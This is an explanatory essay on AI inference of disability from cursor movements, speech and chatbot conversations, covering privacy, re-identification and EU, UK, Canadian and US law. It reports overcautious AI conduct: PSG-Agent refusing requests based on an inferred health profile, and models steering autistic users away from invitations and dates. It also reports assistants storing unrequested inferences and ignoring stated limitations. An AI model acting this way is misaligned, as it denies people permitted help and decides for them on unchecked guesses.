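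Unlike people who take a mouse test, people who use a search engine may not expect anyone to examine how their hands move. In *Population-scale hand tremor analysis via anonymized mouse cursor signals*, White and Horvitz (2019) analysed the pointer movements of 19 million users of Microsoft's Bing over 17 days. They found tremor-like movements in 14.3% of them, far more than the 0.4% to 5.6% of people who have essential tremor, the most common kind. In a separate test of 1,000 people, the same method found tremor in 49 of the 67 who reported shaky hands and 32 of the 933 who did not.

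Speech can also be misleading. Trewin and colleagues give the example of a system that uses pauses in speech to diagnose Alzheimer's disease. It could wrongly diagnose someone who pauses because of another disability or because they are speaking a second language. It could also miss the disease in someone whose speech was already unusual.

Other clues need hardly any analysis. Wald points out that someone whose phone has its screen reader turned on is very probably blind or visually impaired. A preference for large fonts is a weaker sign of the same thing. A regular order of colostomy bags strongly suggests that the buyer has a colostomy.

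### Clues in conversation

People can reveal a condition to a chatbot without naming it. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) uses 240 generated mental health conversations between a chatbot and simulated users, whose profiles came from a US national health survey. The language model playing the users was instructed to treat personal information as private by default. A separate model then read each conversation and tried to infer 21 attributes, such as age, occupation, depression severity and use of medication.

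The second model could recover 33–41% of each profile, and its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. All but one of the conversations exposed at least one sensitive mental health attribute, and 45% exposed all six that the researchers considered most sensitive. Short conversations were not much safer than long ones. But real people may reveal more or less than a model simulating them, and a conversation about mental health is bound to reveal something about it, presumably more than a conversation about other topics would.

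One of Taheri and colleagues' participants, who makes media about blindness and uses ChatGPT to process transcripts, thought it had inferred that they were blind. They could not remember telling it: "I think it picked up on it from all my content." ChatGPT can also store what it infers. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 users. ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without being asked, and 35% of the users had entries containing health information.

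### How the answers change

A language model may give a worse answer to someone it treats as disabled. *AccessEval* (2025) compared answers to ordinary questions with answers to versions that mentioned a disability. By its measures, overall quality fell by more than 42% when the question mentioned a mobility impairment, and answers often relied on outdated assumptions. Mentioning a hearing impairment made the tone more negative than mentioning any other disability did.

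In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested how disclosing autism changes the advice models give. They gave six models everyday dilemmas based on 12 stereotypes and collected 345,000 responses. When the user said they were autistic, Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended turning down a social invitation 74.4% of the time, compared with 15.5% when the user did not mention autism. Across the six models, disclosure made that advice about 2.4 times as likely. The models also became more likely to advise against dates, confrontations and new experiences.

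Newer models have since replaced these six, but the disagreement about their advice still matters. Some of the 11 autistic people the researchers interviewed found the cautious advice affirming, and others found it infantilising. "It takes a statistic and smears it across everybody," one said. An autistic person who is exhausted after work may welcome permission to stay at home, but someone who is lonely might get the same advice every week, which could keep them isolated.

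Mentioning a disability can also lead a model to guess a person's other traits. Hari, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, gave eight open models questions that mentioned a disability and told them to choose the writer's gender, income, education and other traits from pairs of options. One model made a definite choice 97% of the time, although the questions gave little basis for one. Another did so only 13% of the time. The mention of a disability shifted the choices; when the question mentioned a sensory or cognitive disorder, one model guessed that only 6.4% of writers were male. The prompt pressed the models to choose, so they might not volunteer such guesses in an ordinary chat.

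In all these experiments, the disability was stated explicitly. If a model only inferred that a user was autistic, it could change its advice in the same way, and the user would be less likely to realise why.

*PSG-Agent* (2025) describes a design that does combine the two steps. The software extracts a profile from a user's chat history, then refuses requests that seem risky for someone with that profile. Its instructions mention people with diabetes who ask about insulin doses and people with heart conditions who schedule strenuous activity, and state that "small changes in user profile can flip outcomes." Such a system might prevent some harm, but it could also refuse to schedule exercise that a heart patient's cardiologist had recommended. It could misjudge healthy people too, for example by treating a man as diabetic because he asked about his mother's diabetes. One of Taheri and colleagues'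 participants, who does research for clients, had a similar problem when an assistant started to attribute a client's information to them.

Correct information doesn't guarantee suitable answers either. Five of the 12 participants said an assistant had ignored a physical limitation they had told it about. One, who cannot stand because of spinal muscular atrophy, got a warning not to stand up too quickly.

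### Why most of the people flagged may not have the condition

Suppose a detector for hand tremor has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. A company applies it to 10,000 people, of whom 2% have a tremor. (The figures are invented.) The detector flags 180 of the 200 people with a tremor and misses 20. It also flags 5% of the 9,800 people without one, which is 490 people. Of the 670 people flagged, only 180 have a tremor:

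share of flagged people who have the condition = (0.90 × 0.02) ÷ (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 27%

People without a tremor outnumber those with one by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. A detector with the pooled accuracy of the typing studies would do worse. It would flag 1,838 of these 10,000 people, of whom only 172 (9%) would have the condition.

The consequences depend on how a company uses the inference. A phone that detects a user's tremor might enlarge its buttons, while a hiring test that detects one might give the applicant a lower score.

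| Group | People | Phone | Hiring test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tremor, flagged | 180 | They get larger buttons, which they probably need. | They may lose a job because of a disability. |
| No tremor, flagged | 490 | They get larger buttons, which they may have to change back. | They may lose a job because of a disability they don't have. |
| Tremor, missed | 20 | They have to find the setting themselves. | They keep their score. |
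| No tremor, not flagged | 9,310 | Nothing changes. | Nothing changes. |

On the phone, a false alarm is a minor nuisance if one tap undoes the change, so the designers might reasonably make the detector more sensitive. If sensitivity rose to 98% and specificity fell to 85%, the phone would help 16 more people with a tremor and enlarge the buttons for 980 more people who didn't need it. That trade-off would be much harder to justify if the change were difficult to notice or undo, as with a chatbot that quietly becomes more cautious.

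In hiring, a false alarm can keep someone from getting a job. White and Horvitz note that fear and fatigue can also make hands shake, so the test might mark down nervous applicants. But a more accurate detector would not make the test fair. A perfect one would have no false alarms, but it would lower the scores of all 200 applicants with a tremor. The imperfect detector identifies 180 of them, and the 20 it misses are better off because their scores are not lowered.

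### One stutter detector, two uses

Trewin and colleagues draw a similar contrast for stuttering. They say it may be acceptable to detect stuttered speech in order to send it to a more accurate, specialised recogniser, but using the same detector to evaluate a job applicant could be discriminatory, unfair and possibly illegal.

A bank's telephone line might use the first few seconds of a call to choose a speech recogniser. Callers who stutter would dial the same number, answer the same questions and reach the same services as other callers, so the routing could well satisfy the equitable-use guideline against segregating users. But it might stop doing so if the bank updated its main recogniser every month and the specialised one every two years. Callers who stutter would then have a separate and inferior service, perhaps without anyone noticing.

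The bank would also have to avoid stigmatizing callers. An announcement that "we have detected a stutter" would embarrass many of them, including some who don't stutter. The bank could instead play everyone a message such as "take as long as you need", which would not single anybody out.

The guideline on equal privacy is harder to meet. Each routing decision records that a caller probably stutters, so the bank's call logs would in effect list customers who probably have a speech disability. The bank could delete each decision when the call ends. It could also run both recognisers on every call and keep the transcript with the higher confidence score. This would remove the need for a detector, but it would cost more, and the bank would still have to delete the record of which recogniser it used. If a single recogniser worked well for everyone, as one Indonesian experiment suggests may be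 possible, the bank would not need to infer who stutters.

Routing speech to a specialised recogniser can be useful in hiring too. If an applicant who stutters records a video interview, the recogniser may produce a fairer transcript of his answers. The employer could allow this as long as the stutter label and the choice of recogniser never reached the people or software scoring the interview. Restrictions should therefore depend on which decisions the inference can affect. Restricting only the detector would either prevent the fairer transcript or allow the label to influence the score.

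### Why removing names is not enough

Disabled people are often the easiest to re-identify after names are removed from data, according to Trewin and colleagues, though companies often say that removing names protects people. If only one person in a neighbourhood uses a wheelchair, or only one receives deliveries of colostomy bags, an anonymous record that mentions the wheelchair or the deliveries clearly belongs to that person.

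For example, a pharmacy might replace the names of its 20,000 customers with numbers. A neighbour who knows that one woman in the town has a colostomy looks for customers who buy colostomy bags and finds only one. He can then read the rest of her purchases, which might include antidepressants. He could not identify a customer he knew only as a buyer of aspirin, because thousands of records would match.

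The pharmacy would need to pool its records with those of about nine similar towns to hide the woman among ten similar people. It could delete colostomy bags from the data instead, but then nobody could use the data to plan services for people who need the bags. Disabled people with rare conditions therefore have to choose between being recognisable in the data and being left out of it.

Alfalahi and colleagues describe typing as "reflecting unique behavioral profile for every user", so a record of someone's typing movements might identify them even without a name or an unusual purchase. The rhythm of those movements could also reveal that they may have Parkinson's disease.

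Trewin and colleagues describe two ways to give people more control over their data. A proposed addition to the AccessForAll standard would let them state which data they will release, to whom, for what purpose and for how long. In a data co-operative, the people who supply the data would govern its use and share the profits, which could be especially helpful for rare illnesses. Both measures could limit who sees the pharmacy's records, though the woman in those records would be no harder to recognise.

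### What disabled people say about sharing data

Disabled people's views depend heavily on who receives their data and why. Hamidi and colleagues (2018), in *Who Should Have Access to my Pointing Data?*, interviewed older adults who had difficulty using a pointer. They were positive about assistive technology that monitors their abilities and adapts to them, but had strong preferences about how their data should be used and who should have access to it. A related thesis, *Exploring Older Adults' Attitudes Towards Privacy of Adaptive Assistive Technologies*, reports the same pattern from interviews with eight people with essential tremor. In *Using a participatory activities toolkit to elicit privacy expectations* (2020), six older adults used cards, charts and software prototypes to consider privacy choices, and disagreed about whether such technology should collect their data at all.

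These samples are small, but a survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, which Taheri and colleagues cite, had similar results. In that survey, 60% of respondents would prefer an AI reader to a human for sensitive documents if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents would prefer the AI reader if a technology company received the images.

One explanation from Taheri and colleagues is that some people think of themselves as talking to the assistant, while others think of the company behind it. Six of their 12 participants found it easier to tell an assistant about a disability than to tell a person. One was more willing to tell an AI about their blindness than to tell a taxi driver, because drivers had cancelled after hearing about it. Three participants thought mainly about the company and disclosed less. Another had described their disability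 in an assistant's settings and later received a quick rejection for an internship at the company that made it. "I do wonder if they looked at my history," they said. There is no evidence that the company did, but the applicant had no way to find out.

People who share their data may still care about privacy. Findlater and colleagues point out that users may feel pressure to give up privacy to benefit from an assistive tool. A blind participant in the 2026 interviews, who was among the more cautious, had a sighted spouse and a paid visual interpreting service, and recognised that others lacked these resources. McDonald, Massey and Hamidi, in *AI-Enhanced Adaptive Assistive Technologies*, add that the privacy risks are especially serious for people who are vulnerable in several ways.

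Five of the 12 participants were more comfortable with companies reusing their data for a collective purpose, such as research, if nobody could trace the data back to them. A company may not be able to guarantee that anonymity to someone with a rare disability.

### Asking people, or detecting what they need

Asking people whether they have a disability avoids most false alarms and lets them decide what to reveal. But no participant in the 2026 interviews suggested that an assistant should ask. One said they would have answered such a question, and another was uncomfortable with the idea. Participants generally preferred to state a need. For example, a blind participant asks assistants to leave out unnecessary punctuation, like asterisks, and says little else about themselves.

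So a better question would be "Should I leave out symbols that a screen reader would read aloud?" The system should ask everyone, because asking only people it suspects of being blind would reveal the suspicion. It can also learn users' preferences with few questions. Wald describes how to choose among five speeds for a synthetic voice. Testing every pair would take ten comparisons, but the user needs at most three if each answer determines which pair comes next.

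When people don't know what would help, or are tired of answering questions, software can detect what they need without diagnosing them. If a man keeps missing small buttons, his phone can offer him larger ones, whether the cause is Parkinson's disease or a bumpy bus ride. The typing test that achieved at least 92% sensitivity cannot distinguish Parkinson's from other movement conditions, which is a serious weakness for diagnosis but not for choosing a button size. The phone also observes the missed buttons directly, so it doesn't have to make an uncertain inference about a rare condition.

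However, anyone who holds data about a person's needs may be able to infer the disability from it. The computer scientist Krzysztof Gajos helped develop both the Supple interface generator and the mouse test for ataxia and parkinsonism, which rely on measurements of how someone controls a pointer. A company that collected such measurements to adjust its buttons could later use them to look for disease.

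### Keeping data private and guesses open to challenge

Keeping the measurements on the user's own device would make this much harder. It would also be a change of direction, since Hamidi, Poneres and colleagues observe in *The User Privacy of Adaptive Assistive Technologies* that adaptive systems increasingly connect to online services. Processing on the device can sometimes improve both access and privacy. White and Horvitz mention software that filters tremor out of pointer movements before they reach a program. This makes a mouse easier to use and could also stop websites from detecting the tremor.

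Local processing protects people less on a computer that their employer owns or that they share with relatives. It does not protect conversations with a chatbot that runs on a company's servers.

Trewin and colleagues say systems that detect disability-related attributes may need to make their inferences visible, optional and open to challenge. Taheri and colleagues recommend showing users each inference so they can confirm, correct or discard it. One of their participants already checks what assistants have stored, finds it about "90% right" and corrects the rest. Others had never looked, and one learned during the interview that assistants have a memory. So a list of inferences deep in a settings menu would do little good. The assistant could mention a stored fact when it uses one, for example by saying it suggested a restaurant with a ramp because the user once mentioned a wheelchair.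 It should be careful about doing this aloud or on a shared screen.

Dash and colleagues propose intervening earlier, with a tool that predicts which sensitive facts a message might reveal, warns the user and suggests different wording. This could prevent unwanted disclosures, but it gives the user more work and could hide details the assistant needs.

An inference is optional only if people can refuse it without losing the service. *Decoding the Privacy Policies of Assistive Technologies* recommends clearly distinguishing essential from non-essential data. For example, a speech recogniser needs to process a caller's voice, but it doesn't need to keep a record that she stutters. If refusing means going back to a recogniser that barely recognises her speech, she has little choice.

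The right to challenge an inference helps a phone's owner more than it helps a job applicant. If a phone infers a disability and enlarges its buttons, the owner can turn the large buttons off. An applicant who learns that software has marked him down for a stutter must deny or confirm the stutter to an employer who has already held it against him. The employer can spare him that choice by leaving disability detection out of the assessment and asking every applicant what adjustments they need.

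## What do laws and standards require?

Binding laws mostly deal with accessible interfaces and discriminatory decisions. They rarely require a model to be as accurate for disabled people as for everyone else, and they give people only limited power to refuse AI. Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) covers all four areas, but it is a voluntary standard.

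| | Interface | Model accuracy | Decisions about people | Power to refuse or contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems, mostly from December 2027) | Must meet existing accessibility rules | Needs representative data, but not equal error rates | Developers must look for bias and reduce it | An explanation of some decisions |
| UK Equality Act | Service providers must anticipate barriers | Covered only if errors put disabled people at a disadvantage | Bans discrimination and requires adjustments | An adjustment can be an alternative to AI |
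| UK data protection law | No specific rule | No comparison between groups | Restricts automated decisions that use disability | Human review of fully automated decisions |
| Canadian standard (voluntary) | Must meet a technical standard | Must be comparable for disabled people | Must be equitable | A choice of a process without AI |
| Americans with Disabilities Act | Requires accessible services and job tests | Job tests must measure skills, not impairments | Bans tests that unfairly screen out disabled people | An accommodation can be a different test |

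### The EU's broad recital and narrow duty

The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants, marking students' work and assessing claims for public benefits.

The EU AI Act's passage on universal design is Recital 80, in the preamble. Lawmakers wrote there that applying universal design principles to all new technologies and services should ensure full and equal access for everyone who uses AI or might be affected by it. That includes a job applicant who never sees the software that ranks her. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty of its own.

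The binding duty, in Article 16(l) of the EU AI Act, requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, to make it comply with the accessibility requirements of two existing directives. The Web Accessibility Directive of 2016 covers public bodies' websites and mobile apps. The European Accessibility Act of 2019, which has applied since June 2025, covers certain consumer products and services, such as phones, cash machines, e-books, online shops and consumer banking.

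It is unclear how far Article 16(l) extends these directives. They do not already cover software that a private company uses to screen applicants, because it is neither a public body's website nor a consumer service. On one reading, the article applies only where the directives already do, so it adds little for those applicants. On a second reading, it extends the directives' requirements to every high-risk system, so the applicants must get an accessible form. The second reading fits Recital 80 better and gives the article more purpose, but the duty does not apply yet, so courts have not had to decide.

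On either reading, the duty covers only the interface. A video interview could meet this duty and still produce a bad transcript for a man who stutters. An ordinary chatbot or captioning app is usually not high-risk, so Article 16(l) does not cover it. In 2021 the European Disability Forum and other civil society organisations asked for accessibility requirements for AI systems at every risk level. Lawmakers left accessibility in lower-risk systems to the directives and voluntary codes of conduct.

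### Representative data and permission to look for bias

Article 10 of the AI Act requires the data that developers use to train and test a high-risk system to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce them. A developer who deleted the records of slow test-takers, and so removed most screen-reader users, would have trouble showing that the remaining data were representative.

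Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum number of disabled people in a system's data and no limit on the gap in error rates between disabled and non-disabled people. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, but it need not be the same for every group. These rules also do not cover most assistive AI. For example, an app that reads medicine labels aloud to blind people is unlikely to count as high-risk, although misreading a dose could put a user in hospital.

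To find bias against disabled people, a developer usually has to know who is disabled. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats disability as health data, a "special category" that organisations may process only under extra conditions. The AI Act originally made an exception that let providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to the providers of other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

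The exception applies only where the data are strictly necessary, and an organisation that relies on it must meet several conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough for the purpose.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data, protects them with up-to-date security and controls who sees them.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
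- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed them.

These conditions protect people with rare disabilities, who are easy to identify from their data. But they also make it harder to test how well a system works for small groups. A company that has found only 20 people with slurred speech cannot use the exception to pool their data with a competitor's. Once it has corrected a bias, it must also delete records that would help it test the next version.

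For the newly included organisations, Article 4a is only a permission. The maker of a captioning app may now have a legal basis for comparing error rates between deaf and hearing speakers, but does not have to do so. The article also adds to the GDPR's limits rather than replacing them, so it does not clearly let a company use an applicant's disability when deciding on their application.

### Later dates and older systems

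Hiring and benefits software will have to meet Articles 10 and 16 from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026 and calls the postponement the most consequential change. The permission to use sensitive data already applies, so that developers can look for bias before the main duties begin.

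Lawmakers explained the postponement by saying that technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Businesses have a fair complaint, since it is hard to build a product to an unfinished standard. But disabled applicants will now get these protections 16 months later than planned.

A system already on the market in December 2027 is exempt from the new rules unless its design later changes significantly. A private employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in November 2027 and use it for years without the rules ever applying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

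Since February 2025, the Act has banned employers and schools from using AI to infer emotions from people's faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. This should help autistic applicants whose expressions such software might misread. Since the same date, the Act has also banned systems that use biometric data to deduce traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation, but the listed traits do not include disability.

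European law gives people stronger rights to contest AI's results than to refuse its use. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems. The GDPR restricts significant decisions made by software alone and, where it allows them, generally lets people ask for human intervention and contest the result. The EU's highest court confirmed in a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria that people are entitled to a genuine explanation of an automated decision's logic and result, as Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports.

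An applicant often cannot find out which software assessed her, as the dispute over Intuit's video interviews showed. The 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act could help, because a revised Article 77 lets national bodies that enforce equality law request a company's documentation from the authority that supervises AI products. That authority must get the documentation from the company if necessary. The applicant cannot make this request herself, so she would have to persuade the equality body to do so.

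### UK law allows more favourable treatment

The UK's Equality Act 2010 covers work, education, services and public functions, among other areas. Binns and Kirkham examined how UK equality and data protection law apply to AI. They write that an employer is as responsible for discrimination when it lets software choose its staff as when it lets a manager choose.

The most relevant kind of discrimination for AI is usually indirect. This happens when a rule or practice that applies to everyone puts disabled people at a particular disadvantage, and the organisation cannot justify it as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The claimant has to show the disadvantage but does not have to explain why it arises. This helps claimants when even the developers can't say why a model gives someone a low score.

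For most characteristics, the Act protects both sides equally, so an employer generally may not favour either men or women. But a non-disabled person has no claim for direct discrimination when a disabled person is treated better. Binns and Kirkham consider this more favourable treatment lawful and would expect it to be obligatory. Equality law therefore does not rule out corrections that take disability into account when a decision is made, such as a separate pass mark for disabled people, although developers often avoid them for fear of discriminating.

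Organisations must also make reasonable adjustments. Service providers and public bodies have to anticipate what disabled people will need, so a clinic should plan for callers with slurred speech before one calls. An adjustment can be reasonable even if it has "just a prospect" of working. Employers have a narrower duty, which begins only when they know, or could reasonably be expected to know, about a person's disability. An applicant who does not disclose her speech impairment may get no adjustment, though she could still claim indirect discrimination.

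The duty on services does not require a provider to change the fundamental nature of its service. Binns and Kirkham infer that a company whose product is inherently AI would probably not have to offer an alternative without it. A company that sells an AI companion, for example, might not have to. The clinic would have to consider another way to book, because its service is medical appointments and the voice agent is only a way to book them.

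These are strong duties, but disabled people usually have to enforce them by going to court or a tribunal themselves. Someone who sues a service provider and loses may have to pay the provider's legal costs, and few people can get a lawyer. Binns and Kirkham describe the law as a powerful tool that only a minority of disabled people can use in practice.

Public bodies have a further duty to consider how their decisions affect equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to check whether facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The duty also covers disability, so a council that buys software to assess benefit claims should investigate how the software affects disabled claimants before using it.

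### The video interview and the bind

Binns and Kirkham show how equality law and data protection law can conflict. They imagine an employer that uses an AI service to analyse and score video interviews. The model has learned from past candidates and might mistake the effects of a speech impairment for the speech of a weak candidate. Suppose it automatically rejects anyone who scores below 70, and a woman with cerebral palsy scores 62 because she speaks slowly. (The scores are invented.)

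One remedy is to add points to the scores of applicants with speech impairments. Equality law allows this, but data protection law makes it very difficult:

1. Her speech impairment is special category data. Employers can often process such data to meet their duties under employment law.
2. That ground is not enough here, because software alone makes the decision and the decision could cost her a job. The employer needs either her explicit consent or a ground of "substantial public interest".
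3. Consent has to be free. An applicant who fears that saying no will cost her the job is not in a position to give it.
4. UK law lists 23 grounds of substantial public interest. The one on equality of opportunity seems ideal, but it excludes processing for decisions about a particular person. Another covers support for people with a particular disability, but only non-profit organisations can use it.

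The employer may discriminate indirectly if it ignores the impairment, but it may break data protection law if it uses the impairment to correct the score. Binns and Kirkham conclude that in such cases the two laws together could make it impossible to use the AI system lawfully.

They are not sure this is a bad result, because it could stop an employer from making a superficial correction to keep a harmful system in use, and lead the employer to reconsider using the system at all. But they also think it would be a shame if laws written without these methods in mind kept disabled people from benefiting from a carefully corrected system.

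The bind is also narrower than it first seems, because it arises only when software decides alone and needs to know about the disability to decide fairly. The employer has several other options:

| What the employer does | Equality law | Data protection law |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the software reject her at 62 | Probably discrimination, unless the employer can justify it | Possible, with safeguards, if the decision uses no special category data |
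| Adds points automatically because of her impairment | Allowed, and perhaps required | Probably unlawful, for lack of valid consent or another ground |
| Compares scores with and without speech impairments while testing the software | Helps the employer find discrimination | Allowed if the employer meets one of several conditions |
| Asks a trained recruiter to watch the interview and decide | Allowed | The limits on fully automated decisions do not apply |
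| Stops counting speed of speech for anyone | Allowed, and removes this disadvantage | Needs no information about her disability |

The last option is the closest to universal design. It works when the employer can identify the feature that causes the problem and the job does not require that feature. If nobody can identify why the model gives her a low score, the employer would do better to use the recruiter.

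### What the UK changed in 2025

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's rules on automated decisions, with full effect from 5 February 2026. Previously, an organisation needed a person's explicit consent, or a basis in a contract or the law, to let software alone make a significant decision about them. Now it can do so on most legal grounds, but it must tell people about such decisions and let them give their views, have a human intervene and contest the result.

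The strict conditions remain for decisions based even partly on special category data, so the Act did not solve the problem that Binns and Kirkham found. It gave an employer more freedom to let software reject the woman with cerebral palsy without considering her impairment, but hardly any more freedom to let the software correct for it.

The strict conditions apply even to small amounts of special category data, including inferences, according to *When can we use special category data in our ADM?*, guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). This could affect an employer that detects stuttering in order to use a more accurate speech recogniser. Even if the stutter label never reached the scoring software, the employer would have to consider whether the final decision was partly based on that label.

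The conditions do not apply if a person is meaningfully involved in the decision. Under the ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), involvement is meaningful only if the reviewer has the authority to change the result, understands the system's limitations and considers the relevant facts before the decision takes effect. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because they leave decisions about some people unchecked. A recruiter who clicks "confirm" on 200 rejections in one morning is therefore unlikely to count as meaningfully involved.

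The ICO made automated recruitment a priority in 2025 and published its findings in *Recruitment rewired*. The key finding, according to Chambers and Partners, is that many employers are probably relying on decisions made by software alone. Employers may also lack adequate measures to make their use of data fair, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. The ICO did find some good practice, including employers that offered a phone interview or another adjustment to disabled people who could not use the automated process.

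Data protection law can also help people who suspect discrimination. They can ask for a copy of their personal data, which might reveal a score the employer never mentioned. Before starting high-risk processing, organisations must assess its risks and, where appropriate, consult the people affected or their representatives. Binns and Kirkham suggest that disability organisations use these duties to partly make up for the weak enforcement of equality law.

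### Canada's detailed but voluntary standard

Canada's standard, CAN-ASC-6.2:2025, came out in December 2025. Jutta Treviranus chaired the 17-member committee that wrote it, which included disability policy specialists, researchers, public officials and employees of companies such as Adobe. Accessibility Standards Canada can recommend its standards to the responsible minister, but until the government makes this one compulsory, its "shall" requirements bind only organisations that choose to comply.

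The committee left out most numerical limits because it thought precise technical specifications could not cover the variety of disabled people's needs or keep up with changes in AI. The standard concentrates on processes and outcomes instead, which makes it adaptable but harder to audit than a rule setting a minimum contrast between text and background. More precise guidance is supposed to follow.

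The first main part, on accessible AI, covers both the people who make AI and those who use it. Organisations must make the tools for designing, buying, running and monitoring AI accessible, so that a blind programmer can build a model and a deaf manager can help oversee it. AI systems and their outputs must meet the relevant parts of EN 301 549, the European technical standard for accessible digital products, which Canada has adopted. Explanations of how a system works must be in plain language.

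Disabled people must be able to take part at every stage, from deciding whether to use AI to monitoring it afterwards. Organisations must pay them fairly for testing. Before buying a system, an organisation must have neutral experts check that it is accessible and equitable. If the system later stops meeting those criteria, the organisation must stop using it until the problem is fixed.

Under the standard, an organisation that wants to use AI as an accommodation for someone must work with that person to assess possible inequities. For example, a deaf person must be free to choose a human sign language interpreter over an AI one at any time, without penalty. An employer that followed this rule could not replace an interpreter with an avatar just to save money.

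The second main part, on equitable AI, covers accuracy and decisions. Organisations must avoid biased proxies and make sure disabled people are not under-represented in training data. They must adjust their systems to perform comparably for disabled people and others, and report results for disabled people separately.

This requirement addresses model accuracy much more directly than the EU's rules do, but a company could still report a single figure for all disabled people, which can hide a system that fails half of those with speech impairments. The standard does require attention to outliers, so a conscientious company would report more than one figure, but another could report only one and claim to have met the wording on reporting.

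The rules on harm deal better with small groups. An organisation assessing risks must consider more than the majority and give priority to disabled people, who feel the greatest impact. If serious or irreversible harm is possible, it must not postpone preventive measures because it cannot quantify the risk. A company that had tested only 20 people with slurred speech could therefore not use the wide margin of error as an excuse for doing nothing. Organisations must also work with national disability organisations to set limits on unacceptable risk.

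Organisations must keep a public registry of harms, contested decisions and reported barriers, including those from low-impact decisions. Several small failures, such as an inaccessible form, a rejected photograph and a chatbot that cannot understand someone, might together keep a person from getting a service. But a registry entry about someone with a rare disability could identify that person, so organisations have to anonymise reports and get the person's consent before publishing them.

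### Statistical discrimination and the choice not to use AI

The standard also turns Treviranus's argument about outliers into rules on "statistical discrimination", the harm that statistical reasoning does to people far from the average. The committee treats this as a separate problem from biased data and holds that proportional representation cannot correct it.

An organisation must therefore not subject disabled people to AI-assisted decisions unless they understand, give informed consent and have access to an equivalent alternative. This applies even when a human makes the final decision, so it covers far more than the European and UK rules on decisions made by software alone.

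The committee's view of statistics is somewhat too strong, since developers can give small groups extra weight in training. But the remedy doesn't depend on that view, because an alternative helps a woman whose needs aren't represented in any dataset, whether or not better methods could one day include her.

The rules on choice let clients, employees and anyone else affected by a decision ask for a process without AI, or one in which a human directly oversees the AI and verifies the decision. Since everyone can ask, nobody should have to disclose a disability to do so. Organisations must also explain how to correct, contest or reverse a decision.

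The alternative to AI must be equivalent in availability, timeliness, cost and convenience. If a bank's software approves loans in a minute and a human takes three weeks, the human alternative is not equivalent. When AI replaces human decision-makers, the organisation must keep people with enough expertise to make fair decisions about disabled people. If it dismisses everyone who could decide without the software, the right to refuse AI will be of little use. Businesses might reasonably object that keeping these people reduces the savings that led them to buy the software.

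According to an annex, whether a use of data is appropriate depends on what alternative people have. Its example is a hypothetical set of facial recognition data from 100,000 people, over 90% of them without disabilities. An airline could use the data to help flight attendants check passport photographs, as long as a person could identify passengers immediately and nobody faced a delay. Using the same data to control entry to a building would be inappropriate if there were no human oversight or other way in.

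The standard could also prevent some helpful uses of AI. Organisations must not use it for "biometric categorization" of disabled people. The clause is headed "Freedom from discriminatory profiling", so the committee presumably had harmful uses in mind. Read literally, though, it might stop a bank from detecting a caller's stutter in order to switch them to a better speech recogniser, even if the caller agreed.

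There is no public evidence yet that the standard has improved outcomes for disabled people. It came out only in December 2025, and it requires so much that many organisations may adopt parts of it instead of claiming to comply with all of it.

### US disability law

The United States has no federal statute specifically on AI and disability, but the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 applies to decisions made with AI. An employer may not use a test that screens out disabled people, or tends to, unless the test is related to the job and necessary for the business. The employer must also ensure that tests of people with impaired sensory, manual or speaking skills measure the relevant ability rather than the impairment, unless the job requires the impaired skill. That rule closely fits the problem faced by the woman with cerebral palsy, and it comes closer to requiring accurate measurement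 than most of the European rules do.

In 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the law at work, published guidance on applying it to AI. The agency warned that a tool tested for bias by race and sex could still discriminate against disabled people, because each disability is different. It removed the guidance from its website in January 2025, but the statute did not change. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about neutral practices that have unequal effects. Most biased hiring software harms people this way. Applicants can still sue, as some have done over Workday's tools.

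Some states have added their own rules. Under California regulations in force since October 2025, software that measures reaction time or dexterity may discriminate against disabled applicants, and employers may need to provide an accommodation. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups, including disabled people, and has required them to tell workers and applicants when they use it. New York City has required annual bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but the audits compare results only by sex, race and ethnicity.
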